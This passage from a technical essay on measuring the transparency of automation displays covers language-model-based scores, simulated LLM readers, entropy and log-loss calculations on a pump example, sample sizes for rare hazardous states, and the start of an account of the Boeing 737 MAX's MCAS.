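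It would be unfair to expect a program to match the students better than they match each other. If two raters correlate at r and all raters are equally consistent, then a fifth student's ratings should correlate with the average of the other four at

2r / √(1 + 3r).

This gives about 0.46 for function, 0.51 for data and 0.64 for task. The best automatic scores for these ratings reach 0.31, 0.28 and 0.37, clearly worse than one more student would do. The students also only gave opinions and did not try to rebuild a system, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the scores measure replicability.

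Saxon and colleagues also conclude that replicability and style are unrelated, which would mean that the replicability and style scores cover different parts of transparency. Trigram recovery's correlation with style (0.200, p = 0.142) fits this conclusion, but sentence affinity's (−0.331, p = 0.014) is significant by the researchers' own standard. The two replicability scores probably don't measure the same thing, since they relate to style in opposite directions.

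### What lay readers made of the descriptions

Ten crowd workers also read each abstract. They rated their understanding of the system, its fairness and their trust in it, then hid the abstract and answered five questions about which phrases had appeared in it. The researchers used these questions to check for confusion, because an earlier writer had warned that too much information might cause it.

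Workers reported understanding both the task and the function better when the abstract was in plainer prose (correlations of 0.383 and 0.347), but they did not remember its phrases better. Trigram recovery had no significant correlation with memory either (0.199, p = 0.145), so the study found no sign that fuller descriptions confuse people. This is weak evidence that they don't, because recognising a phrase is different from understanding it, and workers spent an average of 35 seconds on the whole survey. Reading one of the abstracts, which has about 120 words, would take most of that time, leaving little for the 11 questions.

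Workers tended to feel that they understood how a system worked when experts rated the abstract as explaining its task well (a correlation of 0.400), but this feeling did not correlate significantly with the experts' ratings of how well the abstract explained the system's function. Saxon and colleagues call the connection illusory, since a detailed account of translating French into Arabic does not explain how the translator works. Display A's line about protecting the pump could create the same false confidence.

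The results on trust and fairness are harder to interpret. Workers trusted a system's accuracy slightly more when its abstract had a high trigram recovery score (0.286, p = 0.034). They also worried less about the system's fairness (0.285), but were less inclined to consider its task ethical (−0.351). Saxon and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that controversial tasks might be common in the papers GPT-2 trained on, which would make papers about them easier to regenerate. If so, the score partly reflects what GPT-2 had already learned about a topic rather than what the abstract discloses.

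The choice of training papers makes this more likely. They included every paper the researchers could collect from the NLP section of a large preprint repository for 2017 to 2020, the same years as the demonstrations. Unless the researchers removed the overlap, GPT-2 may have trained on some of the papers it later had to regenerate.

### Recovering words is not reproducing behaviour

A larger problem would remain even with perfect data, because the person in the replication room has to build something that behaves like the original, whereas GPT-2 only has to produce similar text. Suppose the full account of the pump function is "trip the pump if temperature is high or both pressure and flow are low". For simplicity, the table gives equal weight to each of this sentence's 12 trigrams.

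| Regenerated sentence | Trigrams recovered | States in which its rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| trip the pump if temperature is high **and** both pressure and flow are low | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 8 |
| overheating shuts it down, and so does low flow at low pressure | 0 of 12 | 8 of 8 |

Changing "or" to "and" loses only three trigrams, but under the new rule the pump trips only when all three readings are abnormal. An operator who believed this rule would expect the pump to keep running in four states where it actually trips. The paraphrase recovers none of the trigrams, yet it gets every state right. Sentence affinity would probably give the paraphrase a better score, but the wrong rule would probably score very high too, because it differs from the original by one small word.

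Saxon and colleagues point out that an academic paper may also leave out a system's failures or possible sources of bias, which a transparent account should include. Their method does not lower an abstract's score for omitting information that is missing from the paper too.

### Stronger models as simulated readers

As language models became more capable, later researchers could use one in place of the human in the replication test. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a three-phase protocol for this. The model first receives a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the system being tested. It then receives examples of that system's predictions, with or without explanations. Finally, it predicts the system's output for new cases.

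*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* estimates how useful each type of explanation is to people by measuring how much a simulated reader gains from it. The paper's justification is that earlier work found a positive correlation between the simulated reader's gain and usefulness to people.

Direct comparisons with people are less encouraging. Hong and Roth also gave their volunteers' yes/no questions to a language model. Its predictions matched those of the volunteers 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

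The simulated readers also appeared to gain far more from explanations. The volunteers' accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, while the average gain was about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. These figures are not comparable, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and the volunteers could not. For one set of questions, GPT-3.5's results were:

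| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it tried to answer | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The explanations mostly led the model to answer more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, the explanations would have raised its overall accuracy from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

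Models seem to match people better when both give ratings. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to take the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including transparency. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with people's, much higher than any correlation in Saxon's study. But a model's ratings can favour the same short, clear explanations as people's without the model making the same mistakes when predicting a system's behaviour. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues do not treat the ratings as a direct substitute for human assessment. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared human and model judges on explanations of how a system classified iris flowers, and concluded that the models are not yet good enough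 to replace people.

### When the reader already knows the answer

GPT-2 was often too weak to fill the gaps in a description, but a capable model may supply what the description omits, making the description seem more complete than it is.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and a larger group re-tested the ConSim method and found strong signs of this. Like Hase and Bansal, they chose cases so that a reader who always gave the correct answer would score only 50%. But simulated readers that saw only the task and the names of the possible answers scored above 70% on several datasets. To score that high, the readers had to make the same mistake as the system in at least 40% of the cases it got wrong, even though they had seen none of its behaviour.

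Explanations added little to these scores. When the task was to sort biographies by profession, one method associated the system's concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "professor" and "faculty". The simulated reader scored 71.2% with either explanation. Instructing it to imitate the system generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most when the possible answers were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the reader could not easily work out the answer without them.

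ConSim replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent such shortcuts, but the re-test showed that this creates a different one. An "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label beat every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the system made its decisions. The experiments used fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they also have more knowledge to use instead.

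*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to predict how smaller models would answer questions about a passage. When GPT-5-mini was given a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning on an earlier question, its exact-match accuracy in predicting Llama's next answer rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning also improved its predictions of other models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information that was not specific to Llama, such as what the passage did and did not mention. The 24-point gain alone would greatly overstate how much the reasoning revealed about Llama itself.

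The same error could occur with the pump displays. Engineers commonly protect pumps against low flow and low pressure, and a capable model's training data probably covers this. Given only Display A's text and temperature signal, the model might fill in the missing half of the rule and predict all eight states correctly. Display A would then score as well as Display B. Testing the model without either display would reveal the problem, but if it scored 100% on that test, neither display could raise its score and the tester still couldn't rank them.

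She can avoid this problem by testing a rule that the model is unlikely to guess. For example, she could change the rule on Display B to "trip only if temperature is high and flow is low" and ask what a function with that rule would do. In State 5, where only the temperature is abnormal, a reader that uses the display will predict that the pump keeps running, while one that relies on general knowledge of pumps will probably predict a trip. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* likewise recommends unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several different simulated readers, and extra cases in which the system is wrong.

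Even a model that relies only on the display reads it differently from an operator. It can do arithmetic that was too hard for the people who saw all eight weights of the apartment-price model, and it has no alarms to attend to, so for now its failures are more useful than its successes. If a capable model with unlimited time can't predict an unusual rule from the display, a new operator probably can't either, and the designer can fix the display before recruiting anyone to test it.

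## Measuring transparency as reduced uncertainty

The remaining way to measure transparency is to calculate how much a display reduces an operator's uncertainty. Claude Shannon developed the mathematics for this in the 1940s for telephone engineering. O'Reilly's *Acquiring Information*, a book chapter on modelling how people and systems interact, explains that the information in a message is how unexpected its content is to the recipient. The chapter separates this from the message's meaning, which depends too much on context and prior knowledge for anyone to really model. An entropy score therefore measures how much a display narrows the possibilities, regardless of how the operator interprets it.

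The calculation has four steps:

1. The assessor chooses an unknown, Y, such as the system's next action, its current state or its rule.
2. She gives each possible value of Y a probability before the operator sees the display.
3. For each reading the display can show, she works out the probabilities of Y given that reading.
4. She calculates the uncertainty before and after, and subtracts.

### The calculation for the pump

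If an outcome y has probability p(y), the surprise at seeing it is −log₂ p(y) bits, the same quantity that Saxon and colleagues used to give rare trigrams more weight. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where Σ means adding up over all possible outcomes.

Let Y be whether the pump trips, and use test weighting, in which all eight states are equally likely. The pump trips in five states and runs in three, so

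H(Y) = 5/8 × 0.678 + 3/8 × 1.415 = 0.954 bits.

This is close to the maximum of 1 bit for a yes/no question, because a trip is only slightly more likely than not.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty left once the operator knows the display's reading, X. The assessor calculates the entropy of Y for each possible reading x and averages the results:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x).

Display A shows whether the temperature is high. Its lamp doesn't count, because it lights only after the trip. Half the time the temperature is high and the pump always trips, which leaves no uncertainty. In the other half, the pump trips in one state out of four, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The average is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.811 = 0.406 bits. Display B shows all three signals and the rule, so it leaves no uncertainty.

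The difference between entropy and conditional entropy is the mutual information:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Dividing the reduction in uncertainty by the initial uncertainty, H(Y), gives the share of uncertainty that the display removes, which statisticians call Theil's uncertainty coefficient. It runs from 0 to 1, so an assessor can use it to compare systems with different amounts of initial uncertainty.

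| | Bits left, H(Y\|X) | Bits removed, I(Y;X) | Share removed, I(Y;X)/H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 0.954 | 0 | 0% |
| Display A | 0.406 | 0.549 | 57% |
| Display B | 0 | 0.954 | 100% |

These figures are averages, and a single reading can leave the operator less certain than before. If the display showed only pressure, a normal reading would leave four possible states, and the pump trips in two of them. Her uncertainty would then be 1 bit, slightly more than the 0.954 bits she started with.

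### What each signal adds

A designer can use the same arithmetic to choose which signal to add next. Temperature alone removes 0.549 bits, while pressure and flow alone remove only 0.049 each. These add up to 0.646 bits, but the three signals together remove 0.954, because pressure and flow are mostly useful in combination.

The value of a signal therefore depends on what is already on the display. Adding pressure to Display A removes another 0.156 bits, and then adding flow removes the last 0.250. If the designer added flow first, flow would remove 0.156 bits and pressure 0.250. Scoring each signal separately and dropping those with low scores would be a mistake, because it would remove both pressure and flow and leave the operator with no warning of the trip in State 4.

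The printed rule adds nothing to the score. A display with the three signals but no rule would also get 100%, because each combination of signals always has the same result. The calculation assumes an ideal reader who already knows how likely a trip is for every reading. For Display A, this reader knows that the pump trips in a quarter of the states with a normal temperature, although the display doesn't show this.

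Suppose instead that a newcomer doesn't know the rule and considers all 256 possible rules equally likely. He then gives a trip a 50% chance in every state, so he starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and seeing the three signals removes none of it. Learning the rule without seeing the signals reduces it only to 0.954 bits, while having both removes it entirely. An assessor who wants the score to apply to newcomers has to include their ignorance of the rule in the probabilities.

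### The choice of unknown

The score also depends on what the assessor treats as unknown. The table adds a third design, a single light that comes on just before a trip.

| Unknown | Bits before | Display A | Warning light | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the pump trip? | 0.954 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| What is the cause, if any (temperature, low pressure with low flow, or both)? | 1.811 | 55% | 53% | 100% |
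| Which of the eight states is the plant in? | 3 | 33% | 32% | 100% |
| Which of the 256 possible rules does the function follow? | 8 | 0–50% | 0% | 100% |

If the unknown is the next action, the warning light reduces uncertainty as much as Display B, even though the light gives no reason for the trip. Van de Merwe and colleagues' definition of transparency includes why the automation acts, so an assessor who follows it has to include the cause or the rule in the unknown. The light then reduces uncertainty slightly less than Display A.

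Display A has a range in the last row because it doesn't state a rule. A reader might infer from the temperature reading that a high temperature always trips the pump. That fixes the outcome in four of the eight states and leaves 16 possible rules, or 4 bits. If the assessor doesn't think the display justifies this inference, all 8 bits remain. The strict and lenient raters also disagreed about whether the display justifies it when they scored "inner workings", and the calculation doesn't resolve that disagreement.

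Some researchers treat the observer's idea of the system as the unknown. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) assigns probabilities to the models an observer might have of an agent, and updates them as the observer watches the agent act. One hypothesis it tested on online participants was that behaviour which fits one model should seem about as explicable as behaviour which fits several, if the one model is as probable as the several combined.

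### Confident mistakes

A real reader may believe something false, and a person who is confidently wrong feels no more uncertainty than one who is right. Suppose a reader of Display A is 95% sure in every state that the pump will do what the wrong rule, "trips only when temperature is high", implies. The entropy of his own beliefs, or his subjective entropy, is

−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) = 0.286 bits.

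This is lower than the 0.406 bits that Display A leaves an ideal reader. If the assessor measured transparency by how certain people feel, she would conclude that the display had removed 70% of his uncertainty, which is more than it could remove.

To detect the mistake, she has to compare his beliefs with what the pump does. Log loss is the average surprise at the real outcomes, calculated from the reader's own probabilities. If q is the probability he gave to what then happened, and there are n cases,

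log loss = −(1/n) Σ log₂ q.

He gave the real outcome a probability of 0.95 in seven states and 0.05 in State 4. His log loss is therefore (7 × 0.074 + 4.322)/8 = 0.605 bits, and State 4 accounts for almost 90% of it.

The table shows what happens as he grows more confident in the same wrong rule.

| Confidence in the temperature rule | Subjective entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 0.544 | 0.544 |
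| 95% | 0.286 | 0.605 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.843 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 1.247 |

At 87.5%, his confidence matches the share of states he gets right, and the two measures agree. Above that, he feels more certain but his predictions score worse. At 99.9%, they score worse than a coin toss, which has a log loss of 1 bit.

Log loss also separates the display's shortcomings from the reader's. Even an ideal reader of Display A would have a log loss of 0.406 bits, the conditional entropy, because the display doesn't give enough information to do better. The other 0.199 bits of this reader's log loss come from a false belief. More signals would reduce the conditional entropy, while training or a clearer layout might correct the false belief.

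With Display B, the whole loss would be of the second kind. A reader who misread the rule's "or" as "and", and was 95% sure of the result, would be wrong in four states and have a log loss of 2.20 bits. His subjective entropy would still be 0.286 bits, and the display would still score perfectly on mutual information.

An assessor can turn this into a test by asking people for the probability of a trip before and after they see the display. The fall in their log loss is the information they gained. Someone who knew only that five of the eight states cause a trip would start with a log loss of 0.954 bits, so the reader who ended at 0.605 gained 0.349 of the 0.549 bits that Display A offers.

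With log loss, people get the best expected score by stating what they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hedge. But a single answer of "0%" makes the log loss infinite if the event happens. The assessor can restrict answers to a range, such as 1% to 99%, though the choice of range affects the score. The squared error used for the replication test avoids this problem because it can't exceed 1.

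Calculating the mutual information between people's answers and the system's behaviour instead would be a mistake, because mutual information measures only how closely the two are related, not whether the answers are correct. An operator who was always wrong, saying "runs" before every trip and "trips" whenever the pump kept running, would get the maximum score.

### Where the probabilities come from

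Test weighting is only a convenience. For a real system, an assessor can take the probabilities from operating logs, a simulation or the judgement of people who know the system.

Logs record what really happened, but they cover rare events poorly. If State 4 is missing from a log, every recorded trip follows a high temperature, so Display A scores 100%.

Small samples also make displays look more informative than they are. An extreme case is a display that shows nothing but the time to the second. No reading ever repeats, so in the log each reading has exactly one outcome and the clock appears to remove all uncertainty about the pump. The error is smaller with fewer possible readings, but it doesn't disappear. If a display has r possible readings that have nothing to do with an outcome with c possible values, a log of N independent records will still show an average mutual information of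 about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

An assessor can check for spurious information by shuffling the outcomes in the log and repeating the calculation. Any information that remains after shuffling is an artefact. With eight possible readings and a yes/no outcome, the artefact is about 0.1 bits for 50 records and 0.01 bits for 500.

A simulation can produce as many records as she wants, including records of State 4, but its designers decide how often each fault occurs. If she uses expert judgement instead, she has to ask several experts and check whether their probabilities lead to the same ranking of the displays. Two assessors who use different probabilities will get different results from the same drawing, even though the numbers may look more objective than a checklist score.

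The assessor also needs a probability for every state, which is impractical for a function with 30 yes/no inputs. She needs only 30 probabilities if she assumes that the inputs are independent, but faults often occur together. Suppose low pressure and low flow each occur half the time, as before, but always at the same moment. H(Y) is then 0.811 bits, and Display A leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty. Its score falls from 57% to 38%, even though the display and the frequency of each signal are unchanged.

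*Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) proposes a measure that doesn't use probabilities. Its "user information index" counts how many dimensions of a system's state a user can reconstruct and predict from an interface. The index requires a mathematical model of how the system changes over time, and assumes that the automation works correctly and that the interface presents its content in a form people can use. It also counts every dimension equally, even if one matters more often than another. In the pump example, temperature, pressure and flow would each count once, although temperature decides the outcome in most states.

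### Trivial and important uncertainty

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on how much the outcomes matter. Suppose the pump function also had a status light that was blue or green with equal probability. Uncertainty about its colour would be 1 bit, slightly more than the uncertainty about a trip. An assessor counting in bits would therefore score a display that predicted the colour higher than one that predicted trips.

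She can exclude the status light from the unknown, or weight each mistake by its severity. Weighting is probably necessary in a plant, where failing to expect a trip is worse than expecting one that doesn't happen. But she has to justify the weights, as she would on a checklist.

Numerical unknowns raise a similar difficulty. If an operator has to predict a temperature, being one degree off is much better than being fifty degrees off, but entropy doesn't account for the size of the error. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, therefore replaced mutual information with squared error in part of their work. Their study seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing such calculations on people.

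### The information bottleneck study

More information can also be harder to absorb, and mutual information never falls when a designer adds something to a display. It could not have predicted the convoy study, in which participants accepted more bad advice after the agent added the time of its report. The information bottleneck method deals with this by charging for detail. If X is the full set of inputs, Z is a simplified version of them and Y is what the person needs to predict, the method looks for the Z that maximises

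I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

I(Y;Z) measures how much information the simplified version gives about Y, and I(X;Z) is its complexity, the number of bits it retains about the inputs. The number β sets the penalty on complexity.

Counting only the signals, the pump's Display A has a complexity of 1 bit and Display B has a complexity of 3 bits. Display B scores higher than Display A when β is below about 0.2. The warning light scores higher than both for any β between 0 and 1 because it carries only the 0.954 bits that predict a trip, but it again leaves out the reason.

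Sanneman and colleagues investigated whether such calculations correspond to anything in people's minds. They used explanations of reward functions, which give an automated agent a value for each situation so that it can pursue the most valuable ones. In the main task, the situations were the 25 squares of a grid, each worth between −1 and +1. On one grid, the values fell smoothly with distance from the best square, and on the other they were random.

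Participants saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions, rather than the exact values. Some maps grouped squares with similar values. Others grouped them by column or row, and these were just as complex but less useful. This let the researchers vary complexity separately from distortion, which is the average squared error of the best possible prediction of each value from the map.

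After each map, participants answered two kinds of question. They ranked features of the grid by importance, and the researchers compared their ranking with the true one, pair by pair. The score was the number of pairwise rankings that appeared in both lists divided by the number that appeared in either. Someone who ranked three features and got two of the three pairs right would score 2/4, or 0.5. Participants also drew the best path they could find across the grid. If R is the true value of a path, its score was

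1 − (R_best − R_participant) / (R_best − R_worst).

They then rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. A second task had the same structure but used colours, whose value depended on how much blue they contained.

The grid survey was completed by 51 people and the colour survey by 47. After the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers, 45 remained in each. The table shows the rank correlations.

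| Task | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, smooth values | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, values in steps | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

All correlations reported without a p-value were significant at the 0.001 level. The p-values for workload in the colour task appear to be one-sided, unlike the one for the smooth grid. With 45 participants, two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.24. Complexity did increase workload in an analysis that combined both grids, or both sets of colours, and allowed for differences between individuals.

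The link between distortion and feature ranking is impressive because the researchers could calculate distortion before anyone saw the map. The link is probably weaker for a designer choosing between two reasonable displays, because the experiment included maps that were nearly useless for the task, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

Layout also mattered. In the grid task, the heat map covered the same squares that participants had to cross, while in the colour task they had to apply what they had learned from one picture to another. Sanneman and colleagues think this difference, together with some people finding the best path by guessing, may explain why distortion no longer predicted the quality of participants' paths. Entropy does not capture layout, because moving information to another part of the screen would leave its entropy unchanged.

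The method also has practical limits. The researchers knew the true reward function, and the exact calculation slows considerably as the grid grows. Participants had no time limit and were not trained operators. The researchers tested how well participants used an explanation but did not ask how sure they were of their answers, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether entropy tracks a person's uncertainty.

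### Explainability for a particular user

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, come closer to a direct entropy measure of transparency. They define a model's explainability for a given user as

E = C − H(Ŷ|U),

where Ŷ is the model's prediction, U is a signal that represents how the user sees the case, and C is a constant that keeps the result from being negative. The signal could be an answer to a survey or a recording of brain activity. A model is explainable if someone who knows the signal can be fairly sure what the model will predict. The same model can therefore be explainable to a specialist and opaque to a beginner.

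The researchers then trained models to balance this quantity against accuracy. In one example, a model predicted a day's maximum temperature in a Finnish location from its minimum. As they allowed the model to deviate more from the user signal, its error fell until it matched that of the best model available. In another, a decision tree classified social media posts as appropriate or inappropriate, and the user signal was whether a post contained any of five words common in inappropriate posts. The tree classified 92.9% of the test posts correctly.

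The researchers made the first signal by altering the real maximum temperatures and the second by counting words, so neither came from a user. They also limited the decision tree to 2 bits of conditional entropy, but a yes/no prediction can't have more than 1, so the limit controlled the depth of the tree and had no effect on the user's uncertainty.

Like mutual information, the definition also fails to distinguish a model that always agrees with the user from one that always disagrees. If the model approved exactly the posts that the user found offensive, her signal would predict its output perfectly, and Zhang and colleagues' measure would give the model the highest possible score. She might eventually learn to expect the opposite of her own judgement, but it would be odd to call the model explainable to her before then.

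No published study appears to have scored an automation display by entropy and then tested whether the score predicts operators' understanding. The evidence that it would is therefore indirect and comes mainly from Sanneman's heat maps.

### Conditional entropy as a measure of responsibility

Other researchers have used the same formulas on people and automation to measure something else. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, asked how much a human operator contributes to what a partly automated system does. If Z is the action the system finally takes and Y is everything the automation has sensed, concluded and chosen, the operator's share of responsibility is

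H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

This is the fraction of uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the automation did. If it is 0, the automation fully determines the action and the operator adds nothing. If it is 1, the action is unrelated to what the automation did.

Their example was a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They calculated the operator's share from how well she and the automation could each tell the two apart. When the automation was more than twice as good as she was, her share fell below 20%. When it was three times as good, her share was close to zero, even though she could always overrule it. When they were equally good, her share was between 40% and 60% if both were accurate, and between 60% and 80% if both were poor.

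The operator's share also depended on preferences. When the automation was three times as good as she was, her share was normally under 10%, but it rose to between 40% and 50% if she and the designers strongly disagreed about how serious different mistakes were, because she would then have good reason to ignore its advice.

An operator's share of responsibility can be low at any degree of transparency, because responsibility concerns what she does with the automation's output, not what she can know about it. An operator who copies a black box's recommendations contributes nothing, and neither does one who understands the system thoroughly and follows it because it is always right.

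Douer and Meyer explicitly assume that the system is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record of one system will show every behaviour in its true proportion. These assumptions also apply to an entropy measure of transparency. Learning violates stationarity. If an operator works out the pump's full rule during her first month, a log of that month mixes a novice's predictions with an expert's, and their average doesn't describe either stage. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles, and varying the inputs to see which ones affect it.

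The weapon example also assumes an operator who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the automation is. All the percentages come from calculations, and Douer and Meyer left the comparison with real operators to later work.

### Entropy in eye movements and joystick movements

Two other measures have "entropy" in their names and come from experiments with real operators, so they are easy to mistake for measures of transparency.

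Gaze entropy describes how widely a person spreads her attention. An analyst divides the screen into areas, finds the share of time the person spends looking at each, and puts the shares into the entropy formula. The analyst usually then divides the result by its maximum possible value to get a relative entropy between 0 and 1. With four areas, equal attention to each gives 2 bits, or a relative entropy of 1, and looking at only one gives 0.

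Vogl and colleagues used relative gaze entropy as one of ten indicators of situation awareness in their study of Army aviators, and treated higher values as better. Its average across the screen was between 0.86 and 0.87 in all four conditions. Even so, it had the largest weight in the statistical function that best separated the transparent display from the opaque one. These weights depend on how much a measure varies and on the other measures in the function, so a large weight does not imply a large effect.

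It is also unclear which direction is better. An operator who understands the system may calmly check everything in turn, but one who is lost may search the whole screen for an explanation. The extra panel on the transparent display also gave the pilots another place to look. That alone could have changed their gaze, whether or not they understood what the panel showed.

Behavioural entropy measures how unpredictable an operator's actions are. Goodrich, Boer and colleagues, in *Behavioral Entropy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2004), started from the observation that skilled people with good information tend to act early and smoothly. Under a heavy workload, they anticipate less, and their corrections become larger and more abrupt. The researchers used a simple formula to predict the angle of an operator's joystick from its last three positions, sorted the prediction errors into nine ranges,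 and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution.

Four people then drove a robot through a university building with one hand while answering arithmetic questions with the other. They did this once with direct control and once with shared control, in which the robot handled part of the driving.

| Average of four participants | Direct control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural entropy | 0.70 | 0.46 |
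| Driving performance | 63% | 85% |
| Arithmetic questions attempted per minute | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Arithmetic questions answered correctly | 74% | 83% |

Every participant had lower entropy with shared control than with direct control, and the highest value with shared control (0.56) was below the lowest with direct control (0.63). There were only four participants, but the pattern fits the idea that behavioural entropy rises with workload. Goodrich and colleagues warn against using behavioural entropy to compare individuals, because they set the ranges from one person's movements.

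The robot became easier to drive because it did more of the work, but it may not have given its drivers any more information about itself. Behavioural entropy measures an analyst's uncertainty about what the operator will do next, so an operator who steers smoothly can score well without knowing why the robot has just turned left.

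## Rare events, time pressure and licensing in safety-critical settings

A real pump spends nearly all its time in the normal state, so an average that counts all eight states equally is a poor measure of ordinary running. Plant weighting corrects for this by giving the normal state 99% of the weight and dividing the remaining 1% equally among the other seven, or 1/700 each. These weights are invented, but many real safety functions act even less often.

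The correction makes a poor display look excellent:

| How the participant answers | Test weighting | Plant weighting | States he gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| always answers "trip" | 62.5% | 0.71% | 1, 2, 3 |
| always answers "no trip" | 37.5% | 99.29% | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| expects a trip whenever any reading is abnormal | 75% | 99.71% | 2, 3 |
| expects a trip only at high temperature (Display A) | 87.5% | 99.86% | 4 |
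| applies the rule (Display B) | 100% | 100% | none |

Someone who always answers "no trip" scores 99.29%, despite knowing nothing about the function and missing every trip. The reader of Display A scores 99.86%, which is barely better and only 0.14 percentage points below someone who knows the whole rule.

Entropy has the same problem. Under plant weighting, the uncertainty about a trip is 0.061 bits before the operator sees a display, because "no trip" is nearly always right. Display A reduces this by 75%, to 0.016 bits, compared with a 57% reduction under test weighting, although it still gives no warning of the trip in State 4.

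If an alarm elsewhere signals that something is abnormal while Display A shows a normal temperature, the plant must be in State 2, 3 or 4. The pump trips in one of the three, so the operator's uncertainty about whether it will trip is 0.918 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. These states together have a weight of about 0.4%, so they hardly affect the average.

### Scoring the hazardous states separately

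The simplest remedy is to list the states in which a wrong expectation could cause harm and report a score for each. The reader of Display A then scores 100% in States 5 to 8 and 0% in State 4, with no need to agree on how often State 4 occurs.

If a system has too many hazardous states for this, the assessor can report the worst score next to the average. However, the worst score is sensitive to luck. Suppose 20 people take the test, and each has a 90% chance of being right in each of eight states. If their answers are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one state will score 80% or lower. A bad worst score from a small test is therefore a reason to retest that state with more people.

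The assessor can also weight mistakes by their consequences. Under plant weighting, the reader of Display A makes half as many mistakes as the person who expects a trip whenever anything is abnormal. But the reader misses a real trip, while the other person only expects two trips that don't happen. If a missed trip counts more than twice as much as a false expectation, the more cautious person has the lower weighted error. The assessor should still count false expectations, since an operator who expects a trip may shut down a healthy system.

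### How many trials a low error rate requires

Suppose a tester wants to show that operators misjudge State 4 less than 1% of the time. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, she needs enough trials that an error-free run would have no more than a 5% chance at that rate:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

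This comes to about 300 error-free trials for an error rate below 1%, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. A single mistake raises the 300 to more than 470. At half an hour per simulator run, 300 trials take 150 hours and 3,000 take 1,500 hours.

All of these trials have to be in State 4. If the tester drew cases at plant-weighted frequencies, she would need about 210,000 cases to get 300 in State 4.

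The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials by a few licensed operators are not. Suppose ten operators each answer 30 questions about State 4 correctly. An operator who knows the rule will probably get all 30 right, and one who believes the temperature rule will probably get all 30 wrong. In the extreme case, the 300 answers amount to only ten observations, one for each operator's mental model. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 26% of operators having the wrong model.

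Real answers usually fall between full independence and complete repetition. If each operator does m trials and ρ is the correlation between one operator's answers, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ten operators each complete 30 trials, and the correlation between trials by the same operator is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. More trials with the same operators would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 20.

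Even this may be too generous. Operators at one plant often share instructors and manuals, so a mistake in the training material could mislead all ten. They also learn during the test, and people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike a crew on an uneventful night shift.

Small tests are much better at finding common misunderstandings. If a quarter of operators believe the temperature rule, testing 11 of them gives a better than 95% chance of including at least one who does. A designer can use such a test to learn that a display is bad, but not to certify a very low error rate.

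### The Boeing 737 MAX

The assessor in the pump example knows that State 4 exists, but the tests of the Boeing 737 MAX left out the dangerous combination of events.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which made its nose more likely to pitch up too steeply. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS worked. It acted during manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down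 again five seconds later.

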